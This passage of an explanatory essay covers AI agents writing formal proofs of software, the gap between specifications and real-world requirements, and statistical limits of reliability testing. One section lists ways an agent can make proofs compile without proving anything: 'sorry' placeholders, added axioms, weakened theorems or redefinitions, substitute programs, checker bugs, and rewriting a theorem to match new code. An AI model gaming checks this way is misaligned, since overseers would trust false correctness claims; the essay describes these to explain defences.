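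Cryptographers have two standard ways of proving such properties, and the project uses both. In a symbolic proof, a message is an expression such as enc(m, k), which stands for the text m encrypted with the key k. The attacker controls the network and can read, delete, replay or recombine messages, but can get m out of enc(m, k) only with the key. This assumes that the encryption is perfect, so the proof can rule out errors in how the protocol uses encryption, but not a weakness in the cipher.

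In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can be any efficient program, including one that guesses at random. A typical theorem has this form:

P(the attacker breaks the protocol) ≤ q · P(a related program solves a hard problem) + ε

Here q depends on quantities such as the number of conversations, and ε is a very small allowance for lucky guesses. The proof shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are wrong, the theorem is still true but no longer gives any assurance of security.

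The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model. The trusted part is about three times as long as seL4's C code. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs on their own. According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, the process took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base. Google DeepMind says that expert teams have needed years for similar work.

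EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents proved properties of a test executable that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages. The agents worked with unmodified Signal code, but their proofs did not cover all of libsignal.

Google DeepMind also tried the system on faulty code. According to Schock, the researchers put two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure, which is more informative than a failed attempt to prove it secure. But the researchers already knew about both bugs, and two cases are too few to estimate how often the system would find an unknown one.

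### Proofs that compile but prove nothing

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true if the theorem, its definitions and its axioms stay fixed. An agent that can edit the files, and that succeeds whenever they compile, has easier options than finding a proof:

- It can leave a placeholder. Lean has the command `sorry` and Rocq has `Admitted`, which let people skip a difficult step and return to it later. The file still compiles, in Lean's case with a warning.
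- It can add an axiom. This might be the very lemma it failed to prove, or a contradiction such as 0 = 1, from which every statement follows.
- It can alter the theorem. Take the division program, which needs the precondition y > 0. If an agent adds y < 0, no value of y satisfies both conditions, and the theorem is true whatever the program does. A changed definition is harder to notice. If the agent redefines *Sorted* so that it is true of every list, the theorem about sorting reads exactly as before.
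- It can substitute an easier program. A library that exits as soon as it starts will never crash.

Placeholders and new axioms are easy to catch because Lean and Rocq can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including skipped steps.

Catching an altered theorem requires a copy of the original that the agent can't edit. Google DeepMind's system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the specification that people approved. Anthropic and Theorem generate the theorem directly from the executable, so the agent never writes it. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It compares the finished theorem with the one requested, checks the axioms and runs the proof checker again.

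Keles adds that people discussing new Lean proofs now also consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in the proof checker itself. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but an agent that makes millions of attempts is much more likely to stumble on an unknown bug than a human author who never looks for one. Using several independent proof checkers reduces this risk, since an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them.

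Substitute programs are the hardest to detect, because a legitimate repair also changes the program. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude lost credit for each change to a library and gained some for proving which inputs the change affected. The project also logged and audited every change. Google DeepMind avoided the problem by not changing Signal's code.

Agents can also prove theorems about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. The agents wrote 613,318 lines and proved 18,898 theorems and lemmas. Lean checks each proof, but this doesn't show that the copy behaves like the original C code. Andrews and Zhang test each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and count it only after a second agent has reviewed it. So far 4,071 functions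 have passed, and the accepted work covers 16% of CPython.

These checks can miss a difference between the copy and the original, so the theorems don't prove that CPython is correct. But the project led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of those bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anyone can confirm such a bug by running real Python, even if the Lean copy is wrong elsewhere. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly regard formalisation by AI agents as an excellent way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't yet answer whether the code is correct.

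### Keeping proofs up to date

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 objection about changing programs still applies to automatic solvers, because small edits to a program can break the solvers' proofs. Slides published by Lean (2026) describe this weakness in Z3, a leading SMT solver that de Moura created before he started work on Lean in 2013.

When a proof breaks, an agent can read the error, change the proof and run the checker again. Anthropic and Theorem's project already does this on a small scale. Whenever Claude repaired a library, it had to prove a new theorem about the new executable, and no person had to write any of that proof. To raise the 64 MB limit, the tool generates the theorem again with a larger number, and the agent repeats the proof.

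Proofs about executables may need repair especially often, because adding one line of source code can move instructions throughout the executable, and a new compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source. A proof about the source code would still hold after a compiler upgrade, but it leaves the compiler in the trusted base. Developers who want a smaller trusted base therefore have to redo more of the proof, and they pay for the tokens each time.

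Nobody yet knows how much work these proofs will require over the life of a program. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their results in October and November 2026, so no team has kept proofs like these up to date through years of releases. Lim and colleagues hope that agents will repair proofs as a library evolves.

Changes in what people want from a program are harder to handle. When a bank changes its overdraft rules and updates its software, the proof that the software follows the old rules should fail. An agent told only to make the proof pass could restore the old rules in the code, or rewrite the theorem to match whatever the new code does. The proof checker would accept either. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that people often don't understand the programs their agents write, which makes it harder for them to notice when an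 agent makes the wrong choice. AI can take over most of the labour that the 1979 objection was about, but somebody who knows the bank's new rules still has to approve the new theorem.

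## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A bank's overdraft rules are about customers and their money, but a theorem about a program can only describe the program's inputs and outputs. Whoever approves the theorem has to judge whether the behaviour it describes will give customers the treatment the bank intends. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out what this judgement involves in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997).

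### Requirements, specifications and facts about the world

The scheme separates three statements:

- The requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The specification S describes how the program must behave at its boundary with the world, where it reads signals and issues commands.
- The domain knowledge W describes facts about the world that are true whatever the program does.

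The specification is adequate if R follows logically from the other two:

W, S ⊢ R

A proof like seL4's establishes only that the program meets its specification. Somebody also has to show that the specification, together with assumptions about the world, implies the requirements, and somebody has to find out whether those assumptions are true.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift that must stop at the right floor. The program can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. After the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. If the program switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. But if a worn brake lets the car rise 12 inches, the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip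 over the step, even though the program still meets its specification.

Some requirements cannot be met by any program. A customer might want the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Jackson points out that no program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot detect who pressed which button. W must also describe the world as it will be once the system is running, when people may have changed their habits in response.

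### The accident at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. An airliner slows down on the ground with wheel brakes, with spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) and with thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. A reverser that opens in flight can bring the aircraft down, so the A320's control logic kept the reversers locked until both main landing-gear struts were compressed. The reasoning behind this rule fits the scheme:

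- R: the reversers are available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- W: both struts are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the reversers are available exactly when both struts are compressed.

W and S imply R, but at Warsaw W was false for nine seconds. The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed with the right wing low, and they were flying about 20 knots faster than the recommended minimum. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and each strut needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress.

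The reversers stayed locked until the left strut compressed, and the crew could not override the lock. The spoilers could also open if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots, but this condition was not met either. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions, including landing with a tailwind well above the limit, and listed the braking system's design as a further factor. A proof that the software met S would have been valid but would not have changed this landing. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin later rewrote the crew manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation, which helped identify ambiguities and gaps in that description.

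### A harness that reads only once

For a software library, the world includes every program that calls it. Lim and colleagues constructed a small example of a bug that goes unnoticed because the proof covers only one way of calling the library. The library lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. It keeps the size of the block in `cap` and the current position in `pos`:

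```
read(len):
    if pos >= cap: return 0
    if len > cap:  len = cap        # should be cap - pos
    copy len bytes, starting at position pos
    pos = pos + len
    return len
```

The marked line should cut a long request down to the number of bytes left, but it uses the size of the whole block. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves `pos` to 40. The second request is also for less than 64 bytes, so the library doesn't shorten it and copies bytes 40 to 79. The block ends at byte 63, so the last 16 bytes come from the memory after it, which could contain a password.

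The library's fuzz harness opens a block, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the block. Anthropic and Theorem's method would turn this harness into a theorem that the harness never crashes. The theorem is true, and an agent can prove it.

A stronger theorem about what the harness does would not reveal the bug. On the first read `pos` is 0, so `cap - pos` equals `cap` and the faulty line computes the correct number. Repairing the library would therefore not change the results of any harness run, so any statement about those results is true of both versions or of neither.

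Lim's team propose replacing the fuzz harness with a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a number to go with it, so some inputs make the harness read 40 bytes twice. The harness skips a read when no block is open, since only a faulty program would attempt one. It passes the data to the library unchecked, because the library is supposed to handle bad data.

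The theorem that this harness never fails is false for the faulty library. Proving it would require the loop invariant `pos ≤ cap`, but two 40-byte reads leave `pos` at 80 when `cap` is 64. In the repaired library, `len` is at most `cap - pos`, so `pos + len` cannot exceed `cap` and every read preserves the invariant.

Lim and colleagues describe a proof about such a harness as a proof about every well-behaved program that uses the library. Their example covers less than that, because it never has two blocks open at once, never opens a block of more than 255 bytes and never requests more than 63 bytes at a time. It would miss a bug that occurs only when two blocks are open. Their harness is still far more general than one that reads once.

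The team had AI agents write verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had released. The new harnesses use 89.3% of a library's functions on average, up from 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with over 2,000 functions each, because people could not properly review harnesses of that size. Proofs about the new harnesses are harder because they must cover calls in any permitted order. The team has published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove. Fuzzing with them has uncovered new bugs.

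### Faults outside the proved property

A proof can cover every situation and still leave out the property that matters. A device joining a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that an attacker cannot learn this key or pose as either side. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) describes an attack, KRACK, that can decrypt traffic without violating either guarantee.

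The device starts using the key when the third message arrives. If an attacker blocks the device's reply, the access point sends the third message again, and the device installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. The device may then encrypt two packets, p₁ and p₂, with the same string of bits k, and the attacker can combine the results:

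(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The string k cancels out, so an attacker who can guess p₁ can work out p₂. The earlier proof did not model the installation of the key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger modelled this step in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) and proved that the repaired protocol is secure.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar gaps in security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK. The SPARK prover established all 49,280 verification conditions. For some components these conditions show that the results are right. For two others, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array. Both of these components had serious faults:

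- SSH is a standard for logging in to remote computers. Each session key should be a hash (a kind of scrambled summary) of four items in the order K, H, X, session number. The agent used the order K, X, H, session number. The two computers set up the connection successfully, because that stage does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong when the agent's program talked to OpenSSH, a widely used independent version.
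- FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number. That is right for the smallest version of the scheme, and the code passed the official test examples for that version. The larger versions need more bits per number, and their test examples exposed the fault.

If Philipp had tested the SSH program only against a second copy of itself, both copies would have made the same mistakes and communicated without error. Tests against OpenSSH and the official examples exposed the faults because the agent had written neither. An agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in the code, the specification and its own tests.

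Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two bugs in the verified library libcrux's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, another encryption scheme. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company behind libcrux. Cryspen had just written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

### Specifications written by language models

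A proof checker gives a language model immediate feedback on a proof, but no program can check whether a specification matches what somebody had in mind. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect measures.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. They tested each specification on known right and wrong answers. A good specification of sorting, for instance, should accept [1, 2, 3] as the result for [3, 1, 2] and reject [0, 0, 0]. The researchers had about 756 right answers per problem. They collected ten wrong answers per problem by breaking the reference programs, for example by swapping one operator for another.

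The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 28% of the problems. This figure depends as much on the prover as on the specifications, because a specification counted as accepting a right answer only if a language model could prove in Rocq that it did. With the same prover, specifications written by human experts passed this stage for only 30% of the problems. The prover's weakness could also help a specification, because a wrong answer counted as rejected unless the model proved that the specification accepted it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs.

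*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in four setups on 350 problems. Lean accepted 69% to 96% of the attempts as well formed, depending on the setup and the set of problems, but this check doesn't test whether they describe the right behaviour. Tests on example answers, which covered 189 of the problems, recorded 469 failures. Of these, 357 involved errors in the testing software, and the other 112 came with too little evidence to identify a real mistake. The study therefore can't show how often a recent model gets a specification wrong.

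Testing a specification against right and wrong outputs can miss a faulty precondition. The researchers wrote a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. A program proved to meet this specification could therefore do anything on those inputs.

One of the reference specifications supplied with the problems was also faulty. For a triangle with base a and height h, it required:

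a = 0 → (result = 0 and (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h))

The closing bracket should come right after "result = 0". As written, the whole rule applies only when the base is zero, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. The language model's own specification correctly required a · h / 2.

### Ways of finding mistakes in a specification

A specification is often much shorter than the program, so people can read it more carefully. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, however elaborate the algorithm. The difference in length is smaller for a program that does many different things. The abstract specification of seL4, for example, has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Even a short specification can contain mistakes. The SSH rule fits on one line, but the agent still put two items in the wrong order.

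De Moura's suggestion of using a slow, obvious program as the specification helps people who find programs easier to judge than logical formulas, because they can run the program on examples and look at the results. This works well for sorting. But nobody can write a simpler version of the SSH rule, so a programmer who has misread the standard will probably make the same mistake in both programs. A slow program doesn't help with W either, since a slow, obvious version of the A320's logic would have kept the reversers locked for the same nine seconds.

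A deliberately broken program that still satisfies the specification, such as the sorting routine that fills an array with zeros, reveals a requirement the specification leaves out. But somebody has to break the program in the right way. If no broken version changes the order of two invoices from the same customer, the test won't reveal that the specification fails to require a stable sort.

Attempting a proof can uncover hidden assumptions. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) used a language model to develop a specification for bank transfers. The main theorem was that a transfer never changes the total balance across all accounts, because it subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another. When Farchi asked for a proof, the model's output showed that the formula added up the accounts' names instead of their balances, and that nobody had decided whether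 a balance could be negative.

The model later rewrote the specification in a formal notation and dropped the condition that the sender must own the account the money came from. A customer could have emptied a stranger's account. The proof still worked because such a transfer also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found the omission by reading the specification.

The theorem also doesn't require the two accounts to be different. Suppose a customer with $100 in an account transfers $30 from that account to itself, and the program calculates both new balances from the old one. It stores $70 and then overwrites it with $130, so the bank's total rises by $30. Farchi's proof, written in ordinary mathematics, assumes two separate balances. A proof assistant would have rejected that step without the missing condition. But it would still have accepted the theorem without the ownership rule, because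 attempting a proof exposes only the assumptions that theorem needs.

### Smith's argument that proofs stop at the model

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof can show that a system will behave correctly in the world. He begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected echoes from the rising moon, which its designers hadn't anticipated.

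Smith reasons that a program always deals with the world through a model. The radar system, for example, represented the sky as a set of objects with positions and speeds. Every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world. A proof compares the program with a specification written in the model's terms, but the program acts in the world, which includes everything the model left out. Smith concludes that computer scientists should stop talking about "correctness" and call the result of such a proof "relative consistency", since it shows only that two descriptions agree.

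This goes further than Fetzer's objection that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do, because even a computer that worked perfectly could have misidentified the moon as missiles.

Smith's argument also applies to the scheme of W, S and R, because W is itself a description and may be wrong or incomplete. But once engineers have written W down, other people can question it. "Everything that rises over the horizon and returns a strong echo is a missile" looks doubtful on first reading, and a test pilot could have checked whether both of the A320's struts compress when it lands fast with one wing low. Writing W down doesn't help with facts that nobody has thought of. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about formal methods and AI, makes the related point that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated.

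Another obstacle is that everyday words are imprecise. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and notes that "sale" and "payment" each mean different things to different people. He recommends building the description from a few terms that people can apply reliably. In a description of family relationships, for instance, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin".

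Smith's argument matters more in practice for some programs than for others. A compiler translates between two languages that already have detailed definitions, so W contains little beyond those definitions. A program that has to recognise a missile attack depends on far more facts about the world, and a mistake about any of them could be disastrous.

### Software with no single standard of correctness

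In *Correctness-Oriented Programming with AI*, Keles defines correctness as behaviour that matches intent. The definition applies only if somebody has an intent precise enough to compare with the behaviour. Keles argued in November 2026 that such an intent is less likely to exist the closer software gets to its users, and that no uniform notion of correctness is possible for the closest parts. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines, customers' demands and questions of taste, but no formula.

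In the SPARK project, for example, the agents built a complete messaging program, and the prover showed that the code for drawing parts of its interface has no run-time errors. Philipp writes that no verification condition expresses whether the interface is smooth or visually acceptable, so people have to judge that.

People can still specify individual properties of an interface exactly, as Keles accepts. A team could prove that every button stays on the screen at every window size, or that the contrast between text and background never falls below the 4.5 to 1 that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. But an interface could have all of these properties and still confuse everyone who uses it. Adding more rules would exclude some bad designs, yet two good designers may disagree about which of the remaining ones is best. Proving that the interface follows every rule they agree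 on would not show which of them is right.

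## How much reliability testing can show

Nobody can prove that an interface is easy to use, but a team can test it by watching people try it. Testing needs less preparation than proof, because somebody only has to judge one result at a time. It can also show, with a stated confidence, that a program rarely fails. Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is true, and Donaldson calls it obvious, but it leaves out this useful kind of evidence.

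### From passed tests to a failure probability

The failure probability p is the chance that a program gives a wrong result on one input from its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. Suppose testers pick n inputs independently from that distribution. The program gets each one right with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers choose n so that this number is at most 0.05. A program that fails with probability p or more would then have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. Solving for n gives

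n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 1/1000, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 4,740.

The formula doesn't include the size of the program or the number of possible inputs, so the same 2,995 tests are enough for forty lines of code or forty million, and for a thousand possible inputs or 2⁶⁴. Testing doesn't require a formal specification either. If lawyers could reliably tell whether a draft contract was acceptable, 2,995 acceptable drafts in a row would give 95% confidence that the system gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong.

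The 95% is the chance that the test catches a program that fails on one input in 1,000, not the chance that a program that passes is good. Suppose a company writes 1,000 programs, each with that failure rate. About 50 will pass all 2,995 tests, even though every one of them is bad. How much to trust a program that has passed therefore also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test.

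### Ultra-reliable systems

Critical systems on airliners must typically have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

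If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, that is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If engineers ran one copy of a system that just met this requirement, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

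Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so it needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach this after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

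Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But people make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

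Butler and Finelli show that measuring how often the versions fail together raises the original problem again, because the test would take too long. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a 100-year test would probably not reveal a joint failure.

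Systems that seldom have to act need less testing. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same ten-hour requirement takes only about 1.3 years of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

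Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can trust whatever judges the results. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit for all software. The feasible evidence varies with the system, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control relies on enormous connected systems.

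### How prior evidence changes the calculation

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's belief about the failure rate and updates it after the test. Two numbers, a and b, describe the initial belief. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the paper sets a = 1 and b = 0 in the same formula, which gives t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t = t₀. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing without failure.

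If a = 1, prior evidence is equivalent to b hours of testing without a failure. If engineers can test a system for 1,000 hours and want a 50% chance that it will run for another million without failing, they need b = 999,000. They must therefore be almost as confident in the system before testing as they want to be afterwards.

Engineers can have evidence of reliability before testing begins, such as their method's success on earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if the method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target. Such evidence shortens the trial needed, but not nearly enough for an airliner.

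*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) analyses a similar weakness in expert judgement mathematically. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one input in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt is that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next input is then about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or 1.01%, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. A few passed tests would rule out a system that always fails, but not one that fails on one input in 1,000.

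Proof can provide much stronger prior evidence, because it supports the claim that a program never fails in a particular way. If engineers have good grounds to be 90% sure that a program contains no faults, its chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failure is at least 90%. An observer with no prior knowledge would put that chance at about one in a million after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure.

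The 90% figure needs its own evidence, because the theorem may omit a requirement or the model may be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The later search for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar provides a little of this evidence, but three research prototypes are far too few to justify a figure such as 90% for a new system.

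### Driverless cars

Road testing has the same difficulty because fatal crashes are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than American drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

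That assumes a perfect record. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, or for some 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

Instead, the miles accumulated after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers gives these rates:

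| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

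The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. Injuries are common enough to compare, and the difference in injuries is far too large to be due to chance.

An independent study of older data reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. At that time companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The result ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix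 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of that study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. On the second point, Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

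### Conditions that the bound needs

The 3/p bound assumes that the test inputs come from the operational profile, the tests are independent, every result is judged correctly, and the system does not change. Real tests often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Waymo's figures come from city streets with hardly any snow, so they give no bound for a mountain road in January. Software tests have the same problem when people start using the software differently. Thousands of tests on ordinary arrays would have correctly shown that Bentley's binary search almost never fails on them, but would not have shown what happens with a billion elements.

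Tests are not independent when they share a source. Suppose a system that answers questions about contracts mishandles a clause that appears in one contract in 20. Testers ask it 3,000 questions, all about the same ten contracts. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten contains the clause, so the system can pass every test despite the fault. If the testers instead chose 3,000 contracts independently and asked one question about the clause in each, they would almost certainly discover the fault.

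The more failures a judge misses, the weaker the bound. If a lawyer notices only half of the unacceptable drafts, 2,995 apparent passes show that the failure probability is below one in 500, rather than one in 1,000. If the lawyer never notices a certain kind of mistake, the tests give no bound on how often that mistake occurs.

Strictly, the count of passed tests returns to zero after every update, because the earlier tests were run on the old version. A repair may introduce a worse bug than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, so they show how the fleet has performed over the years but do not bound the crash rate of the next release, which Waymo assesses separately before it goes on the road.

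### Why a low failure probability is not security

An attacker can deliberately choose inputs that are very rare in the operational profile. For example, a login program might accept the right password and also one secret 64-bit code. Testers trying a million codes a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. The failure probability is practically zero for ordinary users, but someone who knows the code can get in on the first attempt.

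Normal use would probably never have triggered the ZIP bug in lean-zip, a crash caused by an impossibly large recorded size. No ordinary archive has such a size, but an attacker can easily make a file with one.

Even software with an enormous record of everyday use contains faults like this. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased AI model found critical vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems. One series of faults let an attacker run code on a Linux machine without any action by its user, and another did the same in Chrome after a single click. Billions of successful page loads are good evidence that the next page will load, but almost no evidence of how the browser will handle a page designed to break it.

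Defenders therefore search deliberately for unusual inputs, for example by fuzzing. But a clean fuzzing run does not give the 3/p bound, because fuzzers tend to produce strange files and often make new inputs from earlier ones, so the inputs do not match the operational profile and are not independent. So although the attack on lean-zip tried about 106 million inputs, we cannot use that number to conclude that lean-zip fails on fewer than about one in 35 million inputs (3 divided by 106 million). Donaldson adds that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on how good the fuzzer is.

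### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test result is right. For sorting, the oracle can be a short program that checks *Sorted* and *Perm*. The oracle problem is that most software has no such program, and a person cannot inspect millions of results.

Fuzzers usually avoid needing to know the correct output by looking for behavior that is wrong in any program, such as a crash or a read outside an array. Csmith instead compared the output of several compilers, which requires several programs meant to do the same thing. A round-trip check works only for reversible operations.

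Many serious mistakes escape all of these. Suppose an office removes an employee's access to a shared folder, but the program still opens the folder for anyone who saved the link. The program doesn't crash, and it displays the folder's contents correctly, but it shows them to an employee who should no longer see them.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls mistakes of this kind logic bugs, and defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. They rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find them, working with past logic bugs and searching for new ones, and found that the simplest methods worked best.

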